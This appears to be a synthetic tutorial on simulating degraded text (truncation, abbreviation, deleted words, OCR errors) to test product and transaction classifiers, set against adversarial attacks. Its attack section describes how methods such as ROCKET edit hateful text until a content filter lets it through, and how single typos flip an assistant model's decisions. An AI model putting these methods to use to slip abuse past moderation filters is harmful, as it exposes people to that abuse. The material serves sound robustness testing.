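# Simulating realistic data degradation to test text classifiers

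## How text loses information before a classifier reads it

A text classifier is a program that reads text and assigns it to one class from a fixed list. A spam filter has two classes. Other classifiers have more, and sort complaints by subject or file bank transactions under headings such as "Transportation" and "Utilities". Developers usually train and test these programs on complete, well-written text. In use, the text often arrives cut short, abbreviated, misspelled or with whole fields blank, so the score from the clean test may greatly overstate how well the classifier works. To measure the difference, researchers damage clean text in ways that imitate these faults and test the classifier again.

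Product classification shows why it is useful to degrade test data. Import duty depends on the category of the goods, and *LLM-Based Robust Product Classification in Commerce and Compliance* (Gholamian, Romani and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of more than 1.3 billion customs declarations worldwide in 2022–23, too many to classify by hand. Gholamian and colleagues write that users often supply very short, abbreviated descriptions, but the public data they used for their tests are much tidier. For example, the entry "Samsung ALC820 mobile phone case Cover Brown" belongs to the class Mobile Phone Cases.

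### What a classifier does and how to score it

Gholamian and colleagues write the classifier as a function f that maps a text x to a class c:

f(x) = c, where x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Each xᵢ is a token, one of the units the program splits a text into before processing it. A token can be a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. The phone-case description has seven tokens if each whole word counts as one, but most language models would split a code like "ALC820" into several tokens.

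A label is the class that a dataset records as correct for a text. Developers split their labelled texts into a training set, which the classifier learns from, and a test set, which they hold back to score the classifier on texts it wasn't trained on. The phone case comes from Icecat, a dataset of computer and electronics products with 489,902 training entries, 153,095 test entries and 370 classes.

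The simplest score is accuracy, the number of right answers divided by the number of texts. It can hide a collapse in the rarer classes, which is why many studies also report F1. For any one class, precision (P) is the share of the texts placed in that class that really belong there, and recall (R) is the share of the texts belonging there that the classifier found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

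Each class has its own F1 value, and there are two common ways to average them. Macro F1 is the plain average, so a class with ten test examples counts as much as a class with ten thousand. Weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its share of the test set.

Suppose a test set holds 90 phone cases and 10 phone chargers, and the classifier gets all of them right on clean text. If the text is then damaged so badly that the classifier labels every item a phone case, accuracy drops only to 0.90. F1 for phone cases is still about 0.95 (precision 0.90, recall 1), but F1 for chargers is 0, so macro F1 is 0.47 and weighted F1 is 0.85. Accuracy alone would not reveal that the classifier can no longer tell a case from a charger.

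### Where the damage comes from

Some information is lost because a field is too short. Visa (2025) allows 25 characters, including spaces and symbols, for a business's name in a card transaction. Its rules forbid cutting a longer name off at the limit, which would turn "NEW YORK HOME HARDWARE DISTRIBUTORS" into "NEW YORK HOME HARDWARE DI". Whoever formats the name must instead abbreviate it, without changing the part by which customers recognise the business. The manual accepts both "NY HOME HARDWARE DISTR." and "NEW YORK HOME HDW DISTR.", so a classifier can receive the same business under two permitted names, one of them without the word "hardware". On airline ticket purchases, the airline's name gets only the first 11 or 12 positions, and the ticket number takes the rest.

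In *Transaction Categorization with Relational Deep Learning in QuickBooks*, Dong, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2025) describe a classifier that reads this text in Intuit's bookkeeping software, which takes in about 6.2 billion transactions a year and has to match each to an account category. They cite the Visa limit to help explain why the descriptions are mostly abbreviated business names. They judged that language models trained on ordinary prose did not capture such text well enough, so they trained a text encoder (the part of the system that turns words into numbers) from scratch on transactions. This is an expensive way to handle a problem caused partly by the short description field.

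People also write too little when they have plenty of room. Anyone bringing goods into the European Union must file an entry summary declaration in the Import Control System 2 (ICS2). According to the European Commission, customs authorities use these declarations to assess safety and security risks before the goods arrive. Each declaration should include a usable description of the goods, but many have not. In *ICS2 et ANTES* (2025), French Customs complained that data quality was still insufficient, that bad entries led to corrections in bulk, and that operators were entering descriptions such as "unknown" and "not available".

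The Commission's remedy is a list of "stop words", terms too vague to describe a consignment. (In text processing, the phrase has an older meaning, common words like "the" and "of" that carry little information, as the textbook chapter *Stop words* explains.) The first customs terms went onto the list in spring 2025. The European Commission's *Introduction of Stop Words/Phrases in the Common Repository* records additions in August 2025, February 2026 and May 2026. The most recent edition took effect on 3 August 2026.

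Sources disagree on how strictly the system applies the list. According to Finnish Customs' *ICS2 safety and security declarations on entry* (2026), a description cannot consist only of a term such as "Gifts" or "Spare parts". Japan Airlines' *Strengthening of Screening for Product Names and Shipper/Consignee Information* (2026), a notice to cargo customers, states that any listed term triggers automatic rejection and that senders may not use abbreviations at all. The May 2026 edition of the list includes "Case", so the full Samsung description would fail under the airline's wording, whereas under the Finnish wording a description would fail only if it said "case" and nothing else. The Finnish version is the more reliable guide, since it comes from a customs authority and the airline has good reason to make its customers cautious.

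Whatever the matching rule, the list is a useful record of what people type. Besides "Accessories" and "Electronics", it contains "Misc", "Merc.", "Dox", "pces", "xxx" and the misspelling "Miscelaneous", presumably because senders kept filing them. It catches only the emptiest descriptions. "Phone cover brn" contains no term from the May edition, so a classifier further down the line would have to interpret it. The United States has been preparing its own check. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *ACE Air, Ocean and Rail CAMIR New Disposition Codes* announced a rejection code for invalid cargo descriptions, open for testing from August 2025.

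Online shops lose information when sellers skip the separate fields for details such as brand, colour and material. A preliminary study in *Towards Open-World Product Attribute Mining* (2023) found that product profiles lacked 80–90% of the attribute values that people had identified, and about 40% of the attribute types. Those figures cover selected product categories and won't apply to every shop, and a value missing from its field may still appear in the description. Missing values can keep a product out of the comparison tables and search filters where customers would find it, according to *SAGE* (2023), which introduces a model for generating them.

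Surveys also lose information when people skip questions. The U.S. Census Bureau fills some gaps from a person's other answers and others from the answers of similar respondents. For example, the school grade someone attends helps determine their level of education. The Bureau warns of bias when the people who skip a question differ from those who answer it. The same bias can arise in product data, where a blank brand field is more likely on some goods than on others because sellers of unbranded items, such as some phone cases, have no brand to enter.

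Converting paper documents to text adds errors in individual characters. Optical character recognition, the software that turns a scanned page into text, can mistake "m" for "rn" or the digit 0 for the letter O. An invoice for the Samsung case might come out with "rnobile phone" and "ALC82O". A person reading quickly may not notice, but a classifier that relies on exact words can no longer match two of the seven words.

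### The phone case as a record

Many classifiers receive a product as a record with several fields. *HSCODECOMP* (Yang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI systems assign customs codes, using records with a title, named attributes, the shop's own category, an image, a price, a currency and a web address. Icecat supplies only a description and a label for the phone case. The other three fields below are invented for illustration.

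| Field | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Samsung ALC820 mobile phone case Cover Brown | Icecat |
| Label | Mobile Phone Cases (under Computers & Electronics → Telecom & Navigation) | Icecat |
| Brand | Samsung | Invented |
| Colour | Brown | Invented |
| Material | Leather | Invented |

Blanking the brand would hardly affect a classifier here, because the description repeats it. The material appears only in its own field, so blanking that field removes the information.

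### Damaging clean text in four steps

The basic procedure is short.

1. Take clean, labelled data, usually a test set. The phone case goes in with its description and its label.
2. Apply a corruption operator, a rule, usually with some randomness, that turns a clean text x into a degraded text x′. A severity setting controls how much it changes, for instance the share of words to shorten. In an example from Gholamian and colleagues, abbreviation turns the description into "samsung alc820 mob. phone case cover brwn".
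3. Keep the label. The product is still a phone case, so the right answer is still Mobile Phone Cases.
4. Run the same classifier on both versions and compare the scores.

Both versions cover the same products and carry the same labels, so the operator causes any fall in the score. If a classifier gets 4,500 of 5,000 clean descriptions right and 4,000 of the degraded ones, its accuracy has fallen from 0.90 to 0.80. The researcher can then look at the descriptions whose answers changed and see which missing or altered words they have in common.

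Giving degraded text the same label as the clean text assumes label preservation, meaning that the correct class hasn't changed. Heavy damage can break this assumption. If the description of a phone case is reduced to "Samsung brown", it could equally describe a phone or a pair of headphones. A wrong answer there isn't evidence of a weakness in the classifier, because the remaining words don't identify the product.

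The classifier's training matters too. Gholamian and colleagues trained their baseline model on clean Icecat entries and tested it on damaged ones, because that mismatch is common in their work at Thomson Reuters. They call the damage an "attack", which is misleading. An adversarial attack searches for a change that makes a given model fail, but their operators shorten or drop words without regard to the model's answers, so the damage is a benign corruption.

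### Why not collect damaged text instead?

Real damaged text is plentiful, but labelling it takes a lot of expert work. Yang and colleagues collected real product records, with their abbreviations and gaps, from a large shopping platform. For each product, two experts gathered information from its web page, extracted the main features, searched official customs rulings, applied the tariff rules where no ruling fitted, and checked the resulting ten-digit code. A senior expert settled disagreements, and another re-labelled a random tenth of the set, disagreeing in 2% of cases. This produced 632 labelled products. Icecat's test set already has 153,095 labels, and a corruption operator can reuse all of them without new labelling work. Damaged text may even be harder to label than clean text, because someone has to recover what the damage removed, and Yang's experts had whole web pages to help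 them do so.

Collected text also lacks a clean version for comparison. In 2025, the best system that Yang and colleagues tested got 46.8% of the ten-digit tariff codes right, compared with 95.0% for human experts. The tariff rules are hard and the descriptions are noisy, but these figures don't show how much each contributes to the gap. Testing the system again on a clean version of the same 632 records would have helped a lot to separate the two effects.

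Researchers also cannot control how badly real data is damaged. To find where a classifier starts to fail, they need the same descriptions with a tenth of the words removed, then a fifth, then half, and real invoices do not come in these versions. Confidentiality is another obstacle. Gholamian and colleagues had seen abbreviated and incomplete descriptions in their company's own data, but ran their published tests on public datasets so that others could repeat them.

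Every operator relies on a guess about what real damage looks like. Gholamian and colleagues drew on people who knew the field data, but they say their framework covers only the damage common in their trade work. It leaves out typing errors, which may be frequent elsewhere. The guess can also be wrong about how the damage is distributed. A hurried sender may abbreviate, omit and misspell in the same line and the next sender do none of it, while a simple operator spreads its changes evenly over the whole test set. Two test sets can therefore lose the same share of words but differ greatly in difficulty, so a comparison with real text is needed to check whether a simulated result predicts the real one.

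The danger grows if developers also train the classifier on their own operator's output. The classifier may learn that "mob." stands for "mobile" and score well on a test set that uses the same abbreviation, but fail when a real sender writes "mbl".

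## How benign corruption differs from an adversarial attack

A hurried clerk could have typed the description "samsung alc820 mob. phone case cover brwn", and so could someone who tried different spellings until a classifier gave the wrong answer. The text is identical, but the first case is a benign corruption and the second is an adversarial attack, so a test score means something different in each.

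### Two definitions

Both definitions need a loss, which measures how wrong an answer is. The simplest loss, written ℓ, is 0 when the classifier's answer f(x′) matches the correct class y and 1 when it doesn't.

A benign corruption draws the degraded text x′ from a probability distribution Q(x′ | x), which gives the chance of each degraded version of a clean text x. The researcher fixes Q before seeing the model, using whatever is known about how senders abbreviate or where a form cuts text off. The quantity of interest is the expected loss:

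L_avg(f) = E_(x, y) [ E_(x′ ~ Q(x′ | x)) [ ℓ(f(x′), y) ] ]

Here E stands for an average, first over the random damage to each text and then over the texts.

An attacker starts from a set A(x) of permitted changes, such as all the texts that differ from x by one word, and picks the member on which a given model does worst:

L_worst(f) = E_(x, y) [ max_(x′ in A(x)) ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

If the loss is either 0 or 1, subtracting either quantity from 1 gives an accuracy. Both formulas include the classifier f, but f affects the choice of x′ only in the second. A researcher can therefore save a benignly corrupted test set and run any number of classifiers on it, but must rerun the attack for each classifier to find its worst case.

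In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made this distinction for image classifiers. They complained that many researchers had come to use "robustness" to mean only adversarial robustness, whereas speech recognition research had long concentrated on street noise and background chatter. They defined corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of corruptions such as fog, blur and pixelation, and adversarial robustness as the lowest accuracy that any small change tailored to the classifier could produce. Their adversarial formula applies the same change to every image. The version above is harsher because the attacker can choose a different change for each text.

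*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) limits how far an adversarial attack may alter a text. An attack succeeds if it changes the predicted class while keeping G(x, x′) ≤ ε, where G is a measurable proxy for how different the original text x and the altered text x′ look to a person.

An attack is guaranteed to do at least as much damage as ordinary corruption only if A(x), the set of texts the attacker can choose from, contains every text that the corruption process Q can produce. In that case the attack does the maximum damage over the set, which is never below the average. This condition often fails for text. For example, an attacker may be allowed to change only two words, while a short database field can cut off half the description.

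### Deleting one word out of seven

Suppose the operator deletes one word, chosen uniformly at random, from the seven-word clean description "Samsung ALC820 mobile phone case Cover Brown". If the classifier fails only when "case" is deleted, its expected accuracy is 6/7, or about 86%. An attacker choosing from the same seven deletions would always remove "case", so the worst-case accuracy on this text is 0.

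The attacker can find the deletion that makes the classifier fail without seeing inside it, by trying the deletions one at a time in random order. This takes at most seven attempts, and four on average.

A researcher can move from the average case towards the worst case by making several random draws and counting the text as safe only if the classifier passes on all of them. With five independent draws, this classifier passes (6/7)⁵ of the time, about 46%. With ten draws the figure is 21%, and with thirty it is 1%. Random draws find the failure quickly here because there are only seven possible changes. If one change in 10,000 caused a failure, a hundred draws would find it about 1% of the time, so a classifier can pass many random draws and still fail under attack.

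The classifier's accuracy falls as more random words are deleted, to 71% after two and 57% after three. Under attack, its accuracy is already 0 after one word, so attacked accuracy doesn't help in deciding how much missing text a system can tolerate.

The failure in this example is the classifier's fault, because a human reader can still tell that "Samsung ALC820 mobile phone Cover Brown" describes a phone case. The word "Cover" gives the same information as the lost word.

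### Purpose, knowledge and constraints

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) list four reasons to search for adversarial texts: to expose security problems, to measure how a model copes with varied input, to explain its decisions, and to produce extra training data. They argue that most papers confuse these purposes, claiming to study security while testing on film reviews that nobody has a reason to attack. Benign corruption serves the second purpose, and sometimes the fourth. It is used to predict how a classifier will perform on ordinary bad input, which an operator can do without any knowledge of the model.

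Attackers need some knowledge of the model, but how much varies. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) divides attacks into white-box ones, which use the model's internal parameters, and black-box ones, which do not. Many black-box methods still rely on the model's confidence scores. Chen and colleagues consider even that unrealistic, since someone trying to get an abusive message past a filter sees only whether it went through. Their method, ROCKET, uses only pass-or-reject decisions. It adds some distracting words, then makes random edits, such as deleting a character, swapping two adjacent ones or inserting a space, and resubmits the text until the decision changes or it runs out of tries. It succeeded 72.4% of the time on a set of hateful tweets, with an average of 18.5 queries, but only 1.1% of the time on a set of spam emails.

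A careless typist can make the same edits as ROCKET, so a study's list of permitted edits doesn't show whether it tested benign corruption or an adversarial attack. ROCKET is an attack because it keeps editing the text until the classifier fails.

A benign corruption must have a plausible origin, whereas attackers have traditionally aimed for changes that people won't notice. A benign corruption can be as visible as "mob. phone", and it can be large, as long as real senders or systems make the same kind of change. Unnoticeable changes are easy to define for images, where a few altered pixels can be invisible, but a reader who sees two versions of a sentence side by side will nearly always spot the difference. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) therefore separates attacks that try to preserve a text's appearance from attacks that try to preserve its meaning.

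Chen and colleagues doubt that attackers need to hide anything. Someone who posts abuse wants it to reach readers intact, and those readers won't mind a stray space inside a swear word. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, reply with cases where appearance does matter. A phishing email must fool the recipient as well as the spam filter, and a fake review is useless if shoppers can see that a machine altered it. One of their examples changes "graced" to "gaced" at the start of a film review, which a reader would probably take for a typing error. Another attack on the same sentence turns "american teen comedies" into "usa childish comedies", which is harder to explain as an accident. An attack can therefore pass the plausibility test for benign corruption, and an ordinary typo may be the most effective way to disguise it.

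### Whether the label survives

Adversarial attacks assume that changing the text leaves its correct label the same. *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2019) defines x′ as an adversarial example if the classifier's answer changes while a human observer would still put x and x′ in the same class. This condition matters because a changed answer can be correct, as when someone edits a review from "good" to "bad". *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) includes the same condition and notes that few of the attacks it surveyed took it into account.

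Benign operators offer no such guarantee, as the reduction to "Samsung brown" showed. Even a cut after four words leaves "Samsung ALC820 mobile phone", which reads as a phone. Under Behjati's definition an attacker couldn't use this cut, but a researcher simulating a short field has to, because the real field would make the same cut. Such cuts limit the accuracy any classifier could reach.

"Benign" here describes the source of the damage, not how much harm it does. Hendrycks and Dietterich use the word differently when they write that a corruption can be benign or destructive depending on its severity.

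In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) sensibly reserve human checking for changes to whole words. They accept character errors automatically because people can usually still read the text. For word changes, they say a person should check whether the original label still fits, and correct the label or drop the example if it doesn't. For example, one of their operators inserts "not" into a sentence, which can change the correct label. This checking takes time, and their tests of deleted words, swapped synonyms and inserted negations used only 200 examples each. If the checkers drop every text that has become ambiguous, the remaining test set will be easier than the data a real system receives.

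### The trouble with calling everything an attack

Gholamian and colleagues describe their abbreviations and omissions as an "adversarial attack framework" and say their method follows Behjati and colleagues. The two methods share little beyond notation and a list of edits.

Behjati and colleagues looked for a short sequence of words that would fool a classifier when inserted into any text. They started with random words and calculated how changing each word's numerical representation would affect the classifier's loss. They then shifted each representation in the direction that raised the loss, replaced it with the nearest real word, and repeated this over many texts. One of their targets was a neural network that sorted news articles into four subjects. Adding the word "abandonware" to the start of every article cut its accuracy from 93.4% to 49.7%. Five chosen words cut it to 25.8%, about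 what guessing would achieve. A bidirectional version of the network, attacked the same way, was still 89.1% accurate after one word was added.

The adversarial attack puts "abandonware" at the start of every article because a search against one network found that word. Ordinary human error wouldn't produce this pattern. Gholamian and colleagues had a language model damage the descriptions by following written instructions, with no such search. Under their definition, a perturbation may change the predicted class, whereas Behjati and colleagues call a text an adversarial example only if its predicted class changes.

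Gholamian and colleagues explain that they use "attacks" to mean faults in the data that limit a classifier's performance, so a careful reader won't be misled. But they report in their abstract that large language models are much more robust than conventionally trained classifiers "when data attacks are present", and a customs authority could easily take this as evidence that such a model resists people who are trying to cheat it. The experiment didn't test this kind of resistance. Someone who searched for the abbreviations most harmful to the language model might find its advantage much smaller, or gone.

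"Adversarial" usually has a narrower meaning. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, the introduction to a widely used software library for such attacks, defines an adversarial example as an input designed to fool a model. Other researchers who design benign tests have distinguished them from attacks more carefully. Moradi and Samwald call their edits non-adversarial, while acknowledging that nearly all of the character-level ones had already appeared in studies of attacks.

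### Corrupting the words that matter most

Some tests use the model to decide where to damage the text but don't search for a change that makes it fail. *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions* (Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues, 2020) compared deleting random words with deleting the words that mattered most to the classifier. It ranked the words with LIME, which removes various words from a text, records how the model's output changes, and estimates each word's importance from the results. Neither strategy deleted common words such as "the".

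The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of two classifiers on two datasets. Bi-LSTM is a neural network that reads the words in order, both forwards and backwards, and FastText is a simpler and faster model. SST2 contains one-sentence film reviews, and DBPedia contains longer encyclopedia entries sorted by category.

| Test set | Words deleted | Bi-LSTM, random | Bi-LSTM, by importance | FastText, random | FastText, by importance |
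|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0 | 89.5 | 89.5 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| SST2 | 1 | 84.7 | 77.0 | 85.3 | 84.8 |
| SST2 | 8 | 76.2 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 71.4 |
| DBPedia | 0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| DBPedia | 1 | 98.5 | 96.3 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| DBPedia | 8 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 89.2 | 90.1 |

The choice of which word to delete mattered a great deal for the Bi-LSTM. On DBPedia, deleting one random word lowered its score by half a point, while deleting one word chosen with LIME lowered it by 2.7 points. The difference was small for FastText, and with eight deletions on DBPedia, random deletions did slightly more harm than chosen ones. FastText may rely on many words, or LIME may rank its words badly, but the experiment can't show which.

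The eight-word results on SST2 call for some caution because the reviews average only 18 words. Desai and colleagues point out that deleting so many words leaves too little information for an accurate answer, so part of the drop comes from reviews that no longer express a verdict.

The stated goal is not to fool the classifier, and the procedure partly fits that goal. LIME ranks the words once, on the clean text, and the damaged text goes into the test set without a check on whether the deletions changed the classifier's prediction. But the operator uses the model to choose which words to delete, so the damage no longer comes from a Q fixed in advance. A test set made for the Bi-LSTM also puts it at an unfair disadvantage when it is compared with other models, because the deleted words are the ones it relied on.

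### Searching through ordinary typos

A fuller search can use only ordinary typing errors. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) used short commands to a digital assistant to test models that pick one option from a list. One was a version of the open model Laya that they had trained further on such commands. When they put random typos into 10% of the words, its accuracy on Portuguese commands fell from 97.3% to 94.4%.

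They then attacked the same model. At each step, their program applied the single typo that most reduced the model's probability for its original decision. One typo was enough to change the decision on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese commands, two changed 59%, and three changed 77.5%. The model had been highly confident in the decisions that flipped, with a median probability of 0.9999. In English, the median case among those that flipped after one typo was "open temperature". Dropping one letter, to give "open temprature", changed the model's decision from a weather query to a request for music.

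The gap between 2.9 points and 27.5% slightly exaggerates the effect of the search, because the attack put a typo into every command, whereas random damage to 10% of words leaves many short commands unchanged. If each word has an independent 10% chance of a typo, a seven-word command has a 48% chance of containing none. But most of the difference comes from choosing the typo, since even a heavier random mixture, with typos in 20% of the words as well as missing accents, missing punctuation and swapped words, left the model 93.0% accurate.

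In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le and colleagues (2022) built a more realistic attack from over 600,000 altered spellings that people had written online. It succeeded about 83% of the time against the language model BERT and 91% against the related model RoBERTa. Each spelling is plausible because people have used it. The frequencies are still artificial, because the attack favours whichever spelling defeats the model, however rarely people use it.

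### Searching for the worst realistic data errors

The search can also be over the rules that produce damage, instead of over individual damaged examples. *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAVAGE, a system that does this for tabular data. Unlike the other tests here, it uses records about income, loans or health, and it normally corrupts the training data and leaves the test data clean.

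The user first states what kind of error to consider, such as missing values or wrong labels, and what share of the rows may change. Each candidate rule has a condition and a probability, for instance "blank the income field in 95% of rows where the applicant is under 30". SAVAGE then alternates between two searches:

1. An outer search chooses which columns the condition should mention. It tries every column singly, keeps the most damaging, adds a second column to those in every possible way, and continues until the damage stops growing or the rule reaches a set length. This is known as beam search.
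2. For each choice of columns, an inner search tunes the cut-off values and the probability. It corrupts the training data, retrains the model, measures the result, and uses the trials so far to pick promising settings for the next one. This is a form of Bayesian optimisation.

An ordinary attack maximises over individual texts x′, whereas SAVAGE maximises over distributions Q. SAVAGE searches for the corruption rule that gives the lowest expected performance, but the rows that lose a value are still chosen at random from those eligible.

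Random testing can greatly underestimate how much corrupted data can harm a model. Zhu and colleagues measured performance partly by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They tried 100 random patterns of missing values on census records with 10% corruption, and the worst left a simple model with an AUC of 0.85. SAVAGE lowered the AUC to 0.58. At 50% corruption, the random result was still 0.85, while SAVAGE's was 0.42.

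Rules written by experts did little better than random ones. On a set of diabetes records, a model trained on clean data had an F1 of 0.95. Corrupting 10% of the rows with a hand-made pattern from an earlier benchmark lowered it to 0.88, and SAVAGE lowered it to 0.81. With 30% of the rows corrupted, the scores were 0.87 and 0.36, respectively. SAVAGE's pattern at the 10% level hid values for people who had type 2 diabetes but no family history of it and at most two pregnancies. In the hand-made rules, the chance of a missing value never depended on the diagnosis.

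Zhu and colleagues use "adversarial" to mean the worst corruption that the user considers plausible, which need not be rare or extreme. They offer evidence that real missing values are mostly systematic, but systematic gaps don't necessarily fall where they do the most harm. In another experiment, they tested all 5,619 combinations of columns that could govern the gaps in a set of employee records, tuning each to do as much damage as possible. Of these, 4,885 reduced AUC by less than 0.08, and only 16 reduced it by 0.24 or more. A real fault might match one of those 16, but SAVAGE doesn't estimate how likely that is.

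### People who write vaguely on purpose

Some senders write vague descriptions to conceal what a parcel contains or to pay less duty. They are responding to officials and tariffs, not searching for inputs that fool a model, and may not know that a classifier exists. But their vagueness still depends on the correct class, because the people with the most to gain from a wrong classification have the most reason to write little. A Q that removes words from all products at the same rate will therefore understate the damage to the classes where senders gain most from an error. The diabetes pattern in SAVAGE has the same structure.

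An adversarial attack usually has to leave the text understandable to people. Someone posting abuse, for example, wants readers to understand the post but the filter to miss it. A sender hiding the nature of a shipment wants to fool the human inspector too, so the text may no longer identify the product to anyone.

Over time the behaviour can turn into an attack. If certain wordings keep getting through, senders will reuse them and tell others. Each shipment is then a slow query that returns one decision. A benign simulation can represent these senders' habits at one moment but not their response to a new classifier. To test that response, a developer needs to search for wordings that get through the new classifier.

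### Which question each test answers

Average-case testing estimates how many mistakes to expect, which is usually what a manager wants to know. If 100,000 descriptions arrive in a day with one random word missing, and all of them behave like the phone case, about 14,000 will get the wrong class. A worst-case figure can't provide that estimate. Moradi and Samwald add that adversarial changes are rare in practice and that finding effective ones usually requires access to the model's internals. The first claim is sound where nobody has a motive to cheat, but the second is weaker because ROCKET needs only the filter's decisions.

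However, the forecast's accuracy depends on how closely Q matches the corruptions that occur in practice. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness using the real-world frequency of each corruption, but their benchmark gives 15 kinds of image damage equal weight. Frosted glass therefore counts as much as ordinary blur, which is more common. A text benchmark that mixes abbreviations, omissions and typos in equal parts has the same weakness.

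Worst-case testing checks whether any permitted change can make the classifier fail. The tester must decide which changes to permit, but doesn't need to know how often each one occurs. It is the right test when someone has a motive to cheat and can try repeatedly, or when a single failure would do serious harm. It also exposes dependence on a single word, which an average would hide. The phone-case classifier scores 86%, for example, but every failure involves the same word.

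A successful adversarial search reveals a real weakness, but a failed one doesn't prove that the classifier is safe, because a better search might have succeeded. ROCKET's 1.1% result on spam emails therefore doesn't prove the spam filter safe. A failed attack can rule out a weakness only when the permitted set is small enough to check completely, like the seven deletions. An average-case estimate has ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the researcher draws more examples.

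The two tests can also disagree about which classifier is better. Suppose classifier A misclassifies a product only when one key word is deleted from its description, while classifier B gets 70% of products right whichever word is deleted and the other 30% always wrong. On seven-word descriptions with one word deleted at random, A scores 86% and B scores 70%. If an attacker chooses the word, A scores 0% and B still scores 70%. A is therefore the better choice for a shop with honest but careless sellers, and B is better for an agency that expects fraud.

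A classifier that does poorly against either adversarial attacks or benign corruption may still do well against the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a training method designed to protect image classifiers from attack made them considerably more robust to everyday changes such as noise and blur, even though attackers had already learned to get around the method.

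## Simulating truncation and omitted words

A simulation needs separate operators for truncation and omitted words, because the two can remove the same number of words and do very different damage. A database field that holds 25 characters always cuts off the end of a long description, while a clerk in a hurry may leave out words anywhere in it.

### Cutting off the end

Write the clean text as N characters, a₁a₂…a_N, counting spaces. Truncation at L characters keeps the first L of them:

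T_L(x) = a₁a₂…a_min(L, N)

The program keeps the first L characters of the text and deletes the rest. "Samsung ALC820 mobile phone case Cover Brown" has 44 characters. A limit of 25, the length of Visa's business-name field, leaves "Samsung ALC820 mobile pho". This removes both "case" and "Cover", so the text reads like the start of a phone's description and nothing in it indicates the category Mobile Phone Cases. The limit would have to be at least 32 to keep "case".

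Systems differ in how they treat the last word. Some may cut through it, as above. Others may drop the partial word and store "Samsung ALC820 mobile", or use three characters for an ellipsis and store "Samsung ALC820 mobile ...". The simulation should copy the real system's behavior, because a fragment like "pho" is still a strong hint of "phone".

A second operator keeps the first k of the n words:

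H_k(x) = (x₁, x₂, …, x_min(k, n))

The program splits the text at the spaces, keeps k words and rejoins them. With k = 5, the result is "Samsung ALC820 mobile phone case". In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026) applied a version of this to product titles from the Indian online shop Flipkart. Their "query shortening" keeps the first four to eight tokens, and it was the most harmful of the nine kinds of damage they tried.

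A limit of k words removes a larger share of a long title than of a short one. If every k from four to eight is equally likely, a seven-word title keeps 83% of its words on average and a twenty-word title keeps 30%. Gupta and colleagues also tested word deletion at a rate of 15%, so their scores for truncation and deletion reflect different amounts of damage.

*Beyond Truncation* (2026), a paper on shortening the answers that language models write, uses a fairer comparison. It compares each shortened answer with the opening of the original answer, cut to exactly the same number of tokens. A researcher could do the same with product descriptions, using two different operators to shorten each one to the same length. Because both versions would be the same length, any difference in score would come from which words the operators removed.

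### Deleting words from anywhere

Independent deletion treats every word alike. For each word the program draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1, and deletes the word if the number is below p:

D_p(x) = (xᵢ : uᵢ ≥ p)

Deleting each word independently with probability p removes a share p of the words on average, but the amount varies from text to text. At p = 0.15, about 32% of seven-word descriptions lose no words. A researcher who wants to remove the same number of words from every text can instead delete exactly r randomly chosen words from each.

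Some damage removes neighbouring words together, as when a stain covers part of a label or a typist skips a phrase. To imitate it, the program fixes a span length s, draws a starting position j from 1 to n − s + 1, and deletes s words from there:

G_s(x) = (x₁, …, x_(j−1), x_(j+s), …, x_n)

Deleting a span does more damage than deleting random words when a description repeats itself in adjacent words, as the phone-case description does with "case" and "Cover". Deleting three of its seven words at random removes both 14% of the time, while deleting a span of three removes both 40% of the time. The span operator also removes words at the ends of the text less often. Only one of the five possible starting positions removes "Samsung", while three remove "phone". If real stains reach the edges as often as the middle, the program should let spans begin before the first word or run past the last.

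In longer documents the unit can be a whole line, such as one item on an invoice or a lost line in a papyrus. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, write a document as n elements, pick k = p·n of them to omit, and keep the rest:

D_modified = D_orig \ D_omit

The backslash means "without". The remaining lines stay in order, with no blank line to mark the gap. The operator isn't useful for a one-line product description because it would either delete the whole description or leave it unchanged.

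The mildest operator keeps only the most important words. The program gives each word an importance score, finds the set S of positions with the k highest scores, and prints those words in their original order:

I_k(x) = (xᵢ : i in S)

Deleting the words with the lowest importance scores first imitates a sender who is short of space but knows which words matter, and who drops "Brown" sooner than "case". The scores can come from labelled data, for instance how much more often a word appears in one class than in the others. They shouldn't come from the classifier under test, because deletion guided by a model's own word rankings makes a poor test of benign degradation.

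### Amputation as a subsequence

Amputation means deliberately removing parts of complete data to simulate missing data. Gholamian and colleagues define it for text as follows:

x_m = (x_(i₁), x_(i₂), …, x_(i_k)), where 1 ≤ i₁ < i₂ < … < i_k ≤ n

Every word-level operator above deletes words without adding or reordering any, so the words of the amputated text are a subsequence of the words of the clean text. A character cut has this property only if it falls between words, because a cut inside a word leaves a fragment such as "pho", which is not a word in the original.

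A program can check the condition in one pass. It finds the first word of the short text in the clean text, searches for each following word only after the previous match, and rejects the short text if it reaches the end of the clean text before finding every word. The check is especially useful when a language model does the shortening, since it may reorder the words or add new ones. The program should ignore capitalization, because the published example of an amputated description, "samsung alc820 mobile phone case", has lost its capitals.

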